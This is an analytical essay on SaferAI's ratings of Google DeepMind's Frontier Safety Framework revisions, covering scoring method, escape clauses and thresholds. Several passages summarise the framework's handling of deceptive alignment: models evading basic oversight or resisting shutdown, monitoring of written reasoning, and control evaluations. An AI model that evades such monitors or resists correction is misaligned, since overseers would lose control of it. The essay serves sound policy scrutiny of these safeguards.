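# SaferAI's assessment of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework revisions

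## The framework, the rater and the scoring method

The Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) is the policy in which Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets out how it plans to detect and reduce severe risks from its most capable models. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores such policies against the risk management of older dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. Google DeepMind has revised the FSF three times since 2024, and SaferAI holds that the September 2025 revision weakened several of the company's commitments. How reliable that judgment is depends on how the framework works and how SaferAI turns a policy's wording into a percentage.

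AI companies write these policies largely because a group of them promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which sets out SaferAI's method, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) count twelve companies that kept the promise and six signatories, including Mistral AI, that had not. The frameworks have since gained some legal force. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must supply one to the EU AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is not yet clear exactly what counts as a violation. Changing "will" to "may" in a framework could therefore have legal consequences as well as affect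 the company's score.

### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page dates version 1.0 of the framework to 17 May 2024, four days before the UK government published the Seoul summit commitments. Version 2.0 followed on 4 February 2025, version 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. These dates are consistent with Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), which reported when version 3.0 came out that the framework is updated at least once a year.

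The framework's basic unit is the Critical Capability Level (CCL), a level of capability at which a model, without mitigations, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Under version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company can set a CCL by identifying the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then finding the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to follow them. A model reaches the first CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, for example, if it can significantly help an actor with few resources to use dual-use scientific protocols, making the actor substantially more able to cause a mass-casualty event. Version 2.0 also has CCLs for cyberattacks and for machine learning research and development (ML R&D), where the worry is that a model could speed up AI progress.

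Google DeepMind regularly tests its strongest models with what it calls early warning evaluations. The company sets an alert threshold for each evaluation, low enough that a model below it should not reach the critical capability level (CCL) before the next round of testing. The gap between the threshold and the CCL is a safety buffer, and the company may test more often or move the threshold if models improve fast enough to shrink that buffer. The evaluators also give the model scaffolding (tools and software that help it complete tasks), because users will do the same after release.

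Once a model triggers the alert, the company assesses how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. Most plans rely on two kinds of mitigation. One kind, security mitigations, keeps outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who steals them can remove the safeguards. Version 2.0 pairs each misuse CCL with a security level from a scale by RAND, a US research organisation. The CBRN level above gets RAND's level 2 because Google DeepMind reasons that a leak would be highly damaging but that actors with few resources are unlikely to manage the theft. Full automation of AI research gets level 4. Google DeepMind says it is referring to the principles behind RAND's levels, not the specific measures RAND lists, which leaves it considerable freedom to choose its own measures. It also makes some mitigations depend on whether the rest of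 the industry adopts them.

Deployment mitigations (safety fine-tuning, filters and abuse detection) counter misuse of a model that is already in use. Here the company has to build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system's risk is acceptable. The framework makes a firm commitment that a model that has reached a CCL will go to general release only after a corporate governance body has found the safety case adequate. The wording on stopping work is weaker. If available mitigations fall short, the response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". SaferAI gives this difference a good deal of attention in its method.

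Version 2.0 separately addresses a second kind of risk, deceptive alignment, in which an AI system purposefully undermines human control. At the first of two CCLs, a model can reason about its own situation and evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out such behaviour. The mitigation is an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. At the second CCL, the monitor is no longer enough, and the company describes ongoing research instead of a mitigation.

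Later versions keep this sequence of threshold, warning and mitigation. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) arranges it as a five-step process in which the company identifies risks, assesses what a model could do without safeguards, applies mitigations, assesses the risk that remains, and decides whether to accept it. The version also adds a lower tier of thresholds, Tracked Capability Levels, for risks the company classes as significant rather than severe.

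### SaferAI and its benchmark

SaferAI published its first company ratings on 2 October 2024. According to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024), Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, and its main funders are the nonprofit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Campos told Chow that the ratings were meant to fill a gap until governments did such assessments themselves.

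SaferAI's 2025 ratings use a risk management framework that Campos and colleagues published earlier that year, which adapts practices from high-risk industries to AI. Three of its authors also signed the 2025 assessment, so SaferAI largely wrote the standard it applies. That's reasonable for a rater, but it isn't a neutral standard that the companies had agreed to.

Three of its terms recur throughout SaferAI's criticism of Google DeepMind. Risk tolerance is the maximum risk a company is willing to accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. Stelling and colleagues give the example of less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. A Key Risk Indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of how high the risk is, most often a model capability. A Key Control Indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well the mitigations work, such as a security level or the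 share of harmful requests that a model refuses. KRIs and KCIs are paired, so that if a model crosses a KRI threshold, the safeguards must meet the corresponding KCI threshold. If they can't, the company should pause.

The FSF translates fairly easily into SaferAI's terms. A CCL is a KRI threshold, and the RAND level paired with it is a KCI threshold for security. The risk tolerance that should govern these pairs is harder to translate. SaferAI says a company should first set its tolerance, then use risk modelling (step-by-step scenarios of how a capability leads to harm) to show that each pair keeps the remaining risk below it. Without a stated tolerance, an outsider can see that a company has chosen RAND level 2 but cannot check whether level 2 is enough.

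### From text to percentage

The 2025 method has 65 criteria in four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers known risks, the search for unknown ones, and risk modelling.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers the tolerance and the KRI and KCI thresholds.
- Risk treatment covers the mitigations themselves, evidence that they work, and monitoring.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can challenge the decision, audit, board oversight, culture and transparency.

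Every criterion has a checklist. Criterion 2.1.1.1, for instance, covers whether a company has defined its risk tolerance "at least qualitatively" for all risks. To satisfy it, a framework must clearly and explicitly state the maximum risk the company will accept in each risk domain, though the maximum may be the same across domains. The company could describe a scenario, or express the maximum as economic damage for cyber risks and as a number of deaths for chemical and biological ones. Of two related criteria, one requires probabilities for the scenarios and the other requires a fully numerical tolerance. The highest score on the qualitative criterion was Meta's 75%, and all twelve companies scored zero on the fully numerical one.

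SaferAI gives marks in fixed steps. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because SaferAI thinks the difference between nothing and almost nothing needs more precision than differences in the middle.

| Mark | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the practice |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partial treatment, sparse and underdeveloped |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
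| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including edge cases |
| 100% | Exemplary treatment of every aspect |

SaferAI scores discretionary language such as "we may consider" lower than commitments such as "we will", because one purpose of a framework is to set practices before a risk arrives, while regulators and the public can still examine them. For some criteria, a company can partly offset loosely worded commitments with third-party auditing, which SaferAI credits because an auditor can verify what the company does.

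SaferAI then combines the marks using nested weights. The qualitative tolerance criterion counts for a third of its group, the group for 80% of the part on setting a tolerance, that part for 35% of its dimension, and the dimension for 25% of the whole. The criterion therefore makes up about 2.3% of the overall score. A company that went from 10% to 75% on it would gain about one and a half points overall, so a single change of wording can be serious and still barely affect the total.

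One researcher did the initial scoring of the first three dimensions, and a second did the initial scoring of governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency between companies. The assessment covers twelve companies on 65 criteria, and SaferAI publishes supporting quotations, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores. When a company changed its framework during the assessment, as Google DeepMind did, the researchers rescored the affected criteria.

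The highest overall score is only 34%. Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational and say it doesn't describe what the industry can achieve today, so a score of 20% is not comparable to a failing exam grade.

### What changed after the 2024 round

In its first round, SaferAI gave six companies scores out of 5, based on everything they had made public, including research papers and system cards (company reports on individual models). The 2025 round, which SaferAI released on 17 July, counts only the frameworks.

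SaferAI gives three reasons. The first is that a framework is a formal commitment to continuing practice, while a model card or paper may only record what a company did once. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red teaming (attacking a model to discover risks nobody had listed) in a 2022 paper. If its framework doesn't include the practice, a rater can't tell whether the company still does it. The second is that companies differ greatly in how much they publish, so counting everything they publish could favour large companies. The third is that model cards vary in depth even between models from the same company, which makes them hard to mark consistently.

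These are decent reasons, but the approach they support disadvantages a company like Google DeepMind, which publishes a great deal of safety research. In July 2025, the company objected that the report did not take all of its safety efforts into account, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The report did leave some of those efforts out, by design.

The change also makes the two rounds hard to compare. Semafor wrote that SaferAI had run "the same analysis" in October 2024, which is wrong because both the evidence and the scale were different. Stelling and colleagues present their method as fixed over time so that readers can track a company's progress, but that can only be true from 2025 onwards. If a company's standing fell between the two rounds, the cause may be a weaker policy, the loss of credit for its other publications, or both.

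### The limits SaferAI admits

SaferAI scores what companies write, so it will underrate a developer with strong internal controls and a terse policy, and overrate one that makes good promises but follows through poorly. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card. They concede that outsiders can't tell the two kinds of company apart without independent audits. They argue that companies should document their practices publicly anyway, so a low score still means the document is deficient.

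SaferAI also says that it assesses the presence of commitments and not their quality. A company can earn a good mark for defining capability thresholds even if it sets them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. I would not take this description quite literally, because the upper steps of the scale do reward rigour and detail. But the method can't show whether a well-described process would work.

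The third limit is that the scores depend on judgement. Reasonable evaluators could disagree about whether an ambiguous passage counts as "partially addressed" (25%) or "moderately addressed" (50%). To address this, SaferAI has several researchers review each score and publishes the reasoning so that readers can reach their own view. Some caution about small differences also seems warranted, because some scores differ between the paper's main results and its appendix. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, has a governance score of 38% in the main results and 42% in the appendix, and several other companies' scores also differ by a point or more.

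A separate problem is that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote. G42 ranked third of the twelve companies, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. This doesn't necessarily reflect generous scoring, since a policy drafted with help from the benchmark's makers is likely to include what the benchmark scores. But the paper describes no separate scoring arrangement for G42, so SaferAI's involvement is relevant to any ranking that places another company below it.

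## The caveat about industry-wide adoption

SaferAI's list of changes that lowered Google DeepMind's scores begins with the company making its mitigations depend on the rest of the industry. In an appendix comparing the framework with version 1.0, Stelling and colleagues object that Google DeepMind added an "explicit dependency" on industry-wide adoption. They don't quote the passage they mean. The closest match is a paragraph in the overview of version 2.0, particularly its last clause.

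### The passage in version 2.0

Google DeepMind opens the paragraph by calling the safety of frontier AI a global public good, an economics term for something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it. It then claims that certain mitigations lose much of their social value unless developers apply them broadly to systems with critical capabilities. A company could believe this and still adopt every mitigation in the document.

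In the next sentence, Google DeepMind asks readers to treat those mitigations as "recommendations for the industry collectively", which means the company is not promising to adopt them itself. It explains that its own adoption would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. It concludes that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

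This last clause is an escape clause covering "the protocols described in this Framework", though the argument leading up to it concerns only "certain mitigations". Google DeepMind describes the whole framework as a set of protocols, including those for detecting dangerous capabilities. Read literally, the clause would let the company stop running its early warning evaluations because a rival had never run any. Google DeepMind probably didn't intend that, since the rest of the paragraph is about mitigations, but nothing in the document rules it out.

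Google DeepMind also doesn't specify which organisations are relevant, how similar their protocols must be, who at Google would decide that the industry had fallen short, or whether the company would announce that decision. An outsider who learned that Google DeepMind had skipped a mitigation couldn't tell whether the company had broken its policy or used the caveat.

### Which commitments depend on other companies

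The company never lists the "certain mitigations", but security is clearly among them. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind presents its security levels as the minimum for the whole field and says they will be of "limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them. For a model that can fully automate AI research, it recommends RAND's level 4 but emphasises that the whole field must adopt it. This is the strongest safeguard in the framework and the one that most plainly depends on other companies. The company warns that the theft of such a model could be catastrophic, and it accepts that protecting one may slow innovation substantially.

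The section on deceptive alignment has a similar condition. Google DeepMind writes that reducing this risk effectively requires safeguards on all AI systems that reach critical capabilities, and it offers its own approach as one possibility for the industry. It addresses its instructions on safety cases and testing to "AI developers" in general.

Deployment mitigations are the firmest part of the framework because Google DeepMind attaches no industry condition to its commitment to review the safety case before general release. That commitment holds whatever competitors do if the caveat covers only security and deceptive alignment, but the company could set the safety case aside if "protocols" in the caveat means the whole framework.

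### SaferAI's objection

Stelling and colleagues call the dependency "similar to a marginal risk clause" and say it detracts from the spirit of risk management. A marginal risk clause lets a company judge a model by the risk it adds to what other companies' models already create. The comparison is reasonable, because in both cases a competitor's behaviour can excuse a company from a safeguard. But the caveat in version 2.0 is broader, because Google DeepMind could use it just by concluding that the industry hadn't adopted similar protocols, without comparing a particular model with others that exist, as a marginal risk clause requires.

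It is hard to tell how much the caveat lowered Google DeepMind's rating, because SaferAI doesn't connect it to a criterion. SaferAI does mark OpenAI down for its marginal risk clause under criterion 2.2.3, which assesses whether risk modelling supports a company's pairs of KRI and KCI thresholds. Google DeepMind scores 50% on this criterion, and SaferAI's objection there is to the marginal-risk provision of version 3.0. The criterion makes up 3.25% of the overall score, so even losing 25 percentage points on it would lower the total by less than one point.

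Elsewhere SaferAI seems untroubled by the industry condition. It quotes the sentence about level 4 and the field as a whole as part of its evidence for a score of 75% on security thresholds. It criticises "generally aligned" as vague and wants security thresholds for misalignment too, but it doesn't mention that Google DeepMind has made level 4 depend on the rest of the industry.

Stelling and colleagues make the fuller argument in the paper's discussion of discretion, where they consider several companies together. If companies measure themselves against one another, they write, one company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the rest. A company with strong security could look at a weaker rival, conclude that its own extra protection achieves little, and cut back. A third company could then cite two weak competitors. Each could truthfully say that it had added little to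 the existing risk, while the total kept rising.

A caveat like Google DeepMind's can also stop standards from rising. Every company would prefer that all of them adopt costly security, but none wants to be the only one that does, a problem game theorists call a stag hunt. If each company waits for the others, they may all wait indefinitely.

Conditional promises can solve this problem if they work in both directions. For example, a company could announce that it will move to level 4 once four named rivals have done so, which would give the rivals a reason to act. Google DeepMind wrote only that its adoption "may depend" on others, which lets it hold back if they do but doesn't oblige it to follow if they go ahead.

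### How Meta and Anthropic treat competitors

Like Google DeepMind, Meta takes competitors into account, but it does so at a different stage, when deciding whether a model is dangerous. Under its framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, a model crosses the threshold only if it "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario". If a rival's model already makes the same attack possible, Meta's model doesn't cross the threshold.

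Anthropic's clause takes effect later, after a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic reasons that if competitors lack equivalent safeguards, its own contribution to the risk would be small, and it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". This wording is about as discretionary as Google DeepMind's. However, Anthropic says that if it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Version 2.0 of the FSF has no equivalent. While SaferAI was finishing its paper, Anthropic went further and removed its commitments to pause unilaterally, though Stelling and colleagues credit it with explaining the change at length in public.

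Their example for Google DeepMind in the same discussion is less accurate. They write that the company assesses its CCLs relative to "widely available" models. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind uses that phrase when discussing adjustments to its recommended security levels, but it defines the thresholds against fixed baselines. The baseline for CBRN is a world without generative AI, and for cyber uplift it is the AI technology of 2024. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind measures all its misuse CCLs against a world without generative AI. A competitor's release can therefore affect only what the company does after a model crosses a misuse threshold, whereas under Meta's policy it could keep a model below the threshold.

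### The case for conditions

The argument for the caveat starts with the fact that thieves and attackers can choose their target. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10% chance per year of having its weights stolen. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 41%. Cutting one company's chance to 1% lowers that figure only to about 35%, while cutting all five to 1% lowers it to about 5%.

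The figures are invented, but they show what Google DeepMind means by reduced social value and where its wording goes too far. A fall of six percentage points is much less than the industry could achieve together, but it is still a benefit. In practice the benefit could be smaller, because thieves who fail at one company may try the next. It could also be much larger if only one company has a model with the dangerous capability. That company's security alone would then determine the risk, and the same improvement would cut the total from 10% to 1%. The argument for waiting is therefore weakest when a company is ahead of its competitors, and Google DeepMind made no exception for that case in its overview.

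The other part of the defence concerns competition. Stelling and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google helped to found. The Forum pointed out in 2025 that static thresholds could disadvantage companies whose competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. If a careful company slows down and a careless one takes its place at the frontier, society may end up with the same risk or more. This argument serves the interests of the Forum's members, but it could still be right. SaferAI doesn't dismiss it, and concludes that companies may need ways to coordinate.

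Both points apply best to expensive security, particularly level 4. They are much weaker reasons for a caveat that could cover the whole framework. Google DeepMind can use an early warning evaluation to learn what its own model can do, even if no other company runs one. Monitoring a model that might evade human oversight reduces the danger from that model, whatever other companies do. Google DeepMind could have limited the caveat to the highest security levels.

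Arguing that the industry needs common rules is also different from reserving the right not to follow one's own. After the Seoul summit, the framework was supposed to show how a company would manage severe risks. A policy that the company may set aside if others do less gives only limited assurance of that, even if the company is right about the collective problem.

### What remains in versions 3.0 and 3.1

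In September 2025, Google DeepMind rewrote the paragraph and removed the escape clause. Version 3.1 has the same text apart from the spelling of "organisations".

| Point in the overview | Version 2.0 | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Some mitigations lose much of their social value unless widely applied | Stated | Stated |
| Status of these mitigations | "recommendations for the industry collectively" | "most effective when adopted by industry as a whole" |
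| They protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection | Stated | Stated |
| Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on what others do | Stated | Removed |
| The framework's protocols as a whole | A "recommended approach" | An "approach" |

Version 3.0 makes a stronger commitment on paper. Google DeepMind still argues that acting alone achieves little, but it no longer says in the overview that it might therefore not act. SaferAI's complaint about an explicit dependency fits version 2.0 much better than version 3.0. Yet Stelling and colleagues list the dependency among the changes that lowered the company's scores. Their table of changes between the two versions contains five changes, all of which lowered scores, and omits the removal of the clause. Google DeepMind did little to draw attention to the improvement, since the section on past changes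 in version 3.0 gives only the dates of earlier versions.

Google DeepMind also dropped the statement that safeguards against deceptive alignment must cover all systems with critical capabilities. But in both later versions, it still says that its recommended security levels will be effective only if the entire field applies them, and that the whole field must adopt level 4.

One of the conditions for adjusting those levels became looser. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind gave the example of a model whose capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In version 3.0, it refers instead to publicly available models with weaker security, and reasons that stronger protection for its own model would then bring limited benefit. Another developer's weaker security can now justify an adjustment without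 evidence that the capability is tolerable.

Version 3.0 also adds a summary of when Google DeepMind will accept a model's risk. A model that has reached a misuse or ML R&D CCL can meet the security condition if its security is at the recommended level, or if the company judges it adequate for another reason, for example because it matches or exceeds what other companies apply to similar models. The company doesn't specify whether it would compare itself with the most careful companies, the average or the least careful. Version 3.1 keeps this alternative and adds that the company may also base its judgement on mitigations already in place. So although Google DeepMind no longer says that its adoption of the whole framework may depend on others, it can still accept less than its recommended security because a competitor has done the same.

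## What versions 3.0 and 3.1 changed

SaferAI's main evidence that the September 2025 revision weakened the framework is a table of five differences between versions 2.0 and 3.0. For each, Stelling and colleagues compare the two texts and name the criteria on which Google DeepMind lost marks.

| Change | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Criteria marked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less specific monitoring | Four kinds of evidence, including misuse incidents and continued testing | "post-market monitoring" | Monitoring of KCIs (3.2.2.1) |
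| Discretion over safety cases | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Monitoring of KCIs (3.2.2.1) |
| Less precise CCLs | AI progress accelerating "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "from historical rates" | KRI thresholds (2.2.1.1) and risk tolerance (2.1.1.1) |
| Comparison with competitors | No such provision, according to SaferAI | Other companies' models count in release decisions | Risk tolerance (2.1.1.1) |
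| Less transparent governance | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" | Advisory and challenge (4.2.2) |

SaferAI's quotations in the table match the framework texts, except for one in the fourth row. In several rows, though, the surrounding text makes the change more or less serious than it appears in the table.

### Monitoring and safety cases

The first two changes concern what Google DeepMind does after it releases a model. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that periodic reviews of its mitigations should draw on misuse incidents, continued testing, monitoring statistics and updated threat models. In version 3.0, it dropped both this list of sources and the word "periodically". SaferAI mentions only the list, but losing the periodic reviews is arguably worse, because a company that reviews its safeguards on a schedule looks for failures even when nobody has reported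 any.

SaferAI cites a sentence from version 3.0's risk assessment section as the replacement, but that sentence is about judging a model's capabilities. The post-deployment step is a closer match for the text that was replaced, and the second change also occurs in that step. The first two rows therefore describe much the same loss, and both changes affect the same criterion.

Version 3.0 weakened Google DeepMind's commitment to update safety cases after release. Version 2.0 required updates, while version 3.0 requires one only if the company decides that monitoring has made it necessary. Google DeepMind also added that a governance function will review material updates, but this applies only once the company has chosen to make one.

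SaferAI gives Google DeepMind 75% for this criterion, the highest mark of the twelve companies. This is odd because Stelling and colleagues support the mark by quoting the same "may be updated" sentence that they list as a weakening. If 75% is the mark after the reduction, the earlier mark must have been 90% or 100%, the only steps above 75% on SaferAI's scale.

The table also omits a stronger commitment on safety cases. Version 2.0 required a governance body to approve the safety case only before general release, meaning public use without significant restrictions. Version 3.0 requires approval before any external deployment and, for models that reach an ML R&D threshold, also before large-scale use inside Google.

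Another omission favours the company. Google DeepMind deleted the sentence that said a response plan might put deployment or further development on hold. It still refuses external deployment without an adequate safety case. But for a model at a misuse CCL, it says deployment safeguards are not a condition of further development, so security is the only stated condition. The old sentence was weak, but nowhere else did the company explicitly mention stopping development.

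### Vaguer thresholds

Google DeepMind changed its threshold for CBRN weapons from help with "dual-use scientific protocols" to "uplift in reference scenarios" that adds expected harm at severe scale. Uplift means the extra ability a model gives an attacker. The company says it has developed specific scenarios for each domain, but it doesn't include them in the framework, so outsiders can't tell what a model would have to do to reach the threshold.

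Version 2.0 had two cyber thresholds, only one of which had a number, although SaferAI writes that both had quantitative benchmarks. A model reached the numerical threshold if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more compared with 2024 AI tools. The other threshold covered drastically cheaper attacks on poorly defended organisations, for example through full automation. Version 3.0 has a single threshold, which a model reaches if it gives "sufficient uplift" for additional harm at severe scale. This is nearly circular, because Google DeepMind doesn't define how much harm is severe or how much uplift is sufficient.

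In ML R&D, the deleted "2x" was only an example, but it gave readers a rough figure to hold the company to. The new baseline, "historical rates", is also less clear, because it could mean the rate from 2020 to 2024 or a more recent one. If AI progress ran at one unit a year from 2020 to 2024 and has since risen to 1.5, a further rise to two units would double the earlier rate but exceed the recent one by only a third.

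SaferAI doesn't mention a smaller edit to the same threshold that may matter more. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development to this extent, while version 3.0 covers only one that "has been used" that way. A model that could double the pace of research, but that nobody had yet used to do so, would no longer meet the definition. Google DeepMind still sets alert thresholds to warn it before a model reaches the CCL.

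The threshold for full automation became more concrete. Google DeepMind had defined it as automating the "AI R&D pipeline" at a competitive cost, and now defines it as automating the work of "any team of researchers at Google" focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. The company could compare a model with a real team, although "any team" might mean one team or all of them.

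Google DeepMind presents the new definitions as an improvement. Its announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), says the company "sharpened" the CCLs to identify the critical threats that warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation. This is compatible with SaferAI's criticism, because a threshold can cover a narrower set of threats and still give outsiders less to check. In version 2.0, the company named greater precision in risk modelling as a goal for future versions, but the published thresholds show little sign of it.

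### Competitors' models and release decisions

Stelling and colleagues misquote version 3.0 on marginal risk. They write, citing a page, that it formally allows "marginal risk increases relative to competitors to justify deployment decisions", but Google DeepMind didn't write that phrase. It is almost identical to SaferAI's title for the row, so it is probably a paraphrase that ended up in quotation marks.

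Google DeepMind says that when it judges whether safeguards against misuse are good enough for release, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low".

SaferAI's paraphrase gets the main point right but makes the provision sound broader than it is. The comparison with other companies' models is one of several considerations, along with how well the safeguards work, the scope of the deployment and the record of past misuse. It applies only to misuse, and the equivalent list for ML R&D doesn't include it. However, Google DeepMind doesn't say how much each consideration counts, so the comparison could decide a close case.

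SaferAI also writes that version 2.0 "contained no such provision". This is correct for release decisions, since Google DeepMind didn't mention competitors' models in its instructions for safety cases, but not for version 2.0 as a whole. That version's caveat about industry-wide adoption let the company's own adoption depend on other organisations, and the company could adjust its recommended security levels by comparing a model with "widely available" ones. It would be more accurate to say that version 3.0 extended an existing kind of comparison from security to release.

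That extension is still a significant weakening. A second model may add little for an attacker who can already use an equally capable one with few safeguards, but a Google product could reach many more people or be easier to use. Google DeepMind treats the scope of deployment as a separate consideration without explaining how to combine it with the availability of similar models.

### The missing councils

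In version 2.0, Google DeepMind introduced its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust & Compliance Council with "such as", so it had not promised that any particular council would make a decision. SaferAI quotes the names without "such as".

But the passage contained two firmer commitments that SaferAI's table leaves out. Governance bodies would review and approve the response plan whenever a model reached an alert threshold, and the AGI Safety Council would periodically review how the company was implementing the framework. Neither is in version 3.0. The company instead promises to assess its own adherence as part of an update at least once a year, with a review by unnamed "appropriate corporate governance bodies". The councils may well still exist and do the same work, but outsiders can't tell from version 3.0 who approves a safety case or how senior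 they are.

### What version 3.0 added

The largest addition is a CCL for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, leading to additional expected harm at severe scale. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and recommends RAND's level 2 security for it, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly enough for society to respond. Flynn and colleagues say the addition builds on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people.

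They also say the revision addresses future models that might interfere with attempts to direct, modify or shut them down. Most of the new material on this is in the ML R&D section. The company extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use because it reasons that a model able to accelerate AI research may act in unintended ways while helping to build other models.

The separate section on misalignment became more tentative. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind called automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning "an effective mitigation" for the first threshold. In version 3.0, it called this monitoring "one possible mitigation" and described the whole section as "illustrative only". The company also removed its recommendation that developers run control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold against a model trying to undermine human control. SaferAI's table doesn't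 list any of these changes as weakenings, so it understates how much the section was weakened.

SaferAI does credit the framework's wider coverage of risks. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind is the only one of the twelve companies to cover all four risk domains they suggest: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and ML R&D. It scores 43% on that criterion, second to OpenAI's 63%. Version 2.0 had no manipulation threshold, so Google DeepMind covers all four domains only because of the revision that SaferAI otherwise criticises.

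### Edits without reasons

More broadly, SaferAI criticizes companies for changing their commitments without explaining why. Stelling and colleagues accept that an edit may correct a badly calibrated commitment, and that a company may strengthen its internal practice while simplifying its public document. But they argue that outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening unless the company publishes a change log with reasons. They think this matters most when a company revises its framework close to an important release.

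The complaint is well founded for version 3.0. Flynn and colleagues give a general reason for redefining the CCLs, but they don't explain why safety case updates became discretionary, why the monitoring list and the council names disappeared, or why other companies' models now count in release decisions. Google DeepMind explained its earlier changes better, giving reasons in footnotes to version 2.0 for removing a risk domain called Autonomy and for changing its deployment process since version 1.0.

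Given SaferAI's concession, its table shows that Google DeepMind promised less in several places, but not that the company's safeguards got worse. The reduced commitments still matter to anyone who wants to hold the company to what it promised.

### Tracked Capability Levels

The main change in version 3.1 is the addition of Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), a new kind of threshold below the CCLs. Google DeepMind defines a TCL as a capability that could, without mitigations, create a heightened risk of "significant" harm, rather than the "severe" harm that CCLs concern. Reaching a TCL is itself a reason to act, whereas reaching an alert threshold indicates that a model may soon reach a CCL.

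When a model reaches a TCL, the company assesses the risk that remains after mitigations, and a governance function must accept that risk before external deployment. A model at a CCL also needs a safety case. There are two TCLs so far. The CBRN TCL covers models that help actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe attacks. The other, called Stealth and Situational Awareness, covers models that might evade oversight and undermine human control.

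The change also relates to SaferAI's criticism of Google DeepMind's qualitative thresholds. Stelling and colleagues scored these at 25%, partly because Google DeepMind used a single threshold "without gradation" except for instrumental reasoning, the ability behind its misalignment CCLs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each got 50% for having tiers that trigger different responses. The criticism was slightly unfair to version 3.0, which also had two ML R&D levels with different security recommendations. SaferAI's paper doesn't assess version 3.1, so the comparison below is not SaferAI's.

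| Domain | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | One CCL | One TCL, one CCL |
| Cyber | One CCL | One CCL |
| Harmful manipulation | One CCL | One CCL |
| ML R&D | Two CCLs | Two CCLs |
| Misalignment | Two exploratory CCLs | One TCL, in a joint domain with ML R&D |

By this count, version 3.1 fully answers the complaint only for CBRN. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI, a research organisation that gave input on version 2.0, welcomes the TCLs as good practice but points out that the company never explains where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. Because the two CBRN tiers differ in little else, outsiders know that Google DeepMind intends to act earlier but can't tell how much earlier. The company appears to be using the new tier, since its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate CCL and TCL assessments for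 CBRN.

The misalignment row is harder to judge. The new TCL has nearly the same definition as the first of the old CCLs, so Google DeepMind now classifies the same capability under significant risk. It removed the second CCL, which covered models whose reasoning a monitor can no longer keep in check. But the old thresholds were illustrative and had no criteria for accepting risk, whereas Google DeepMind now says it "will" assess the risk periodically once a model reaches the TCL, and "will" apply further safeguards if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable. The commitment for the first threshold is therefore firmer, but the framework no longer specifically addresses the second, harder case.

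### Security Level 2+

Version 3.1 also raises the recommended security for all three misuse CCLs from level 2 to a new Security Level 2+. The new level builds on RAND's level 2 by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google DeepMind's examples include background checks for staff with sensitive access, a dedicated insider risk team, simulated attacks by advanced adversaries and round-the-clock incident response.

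This is a real improvement, though Google DeepMind says only that the measures "may include" these examples. Its rationale for the CBRN level has barely changed and doesn't explain the increase. The levels for the two ML R&D thresholds remain at 3 and 4.

### What the new change log leaves out

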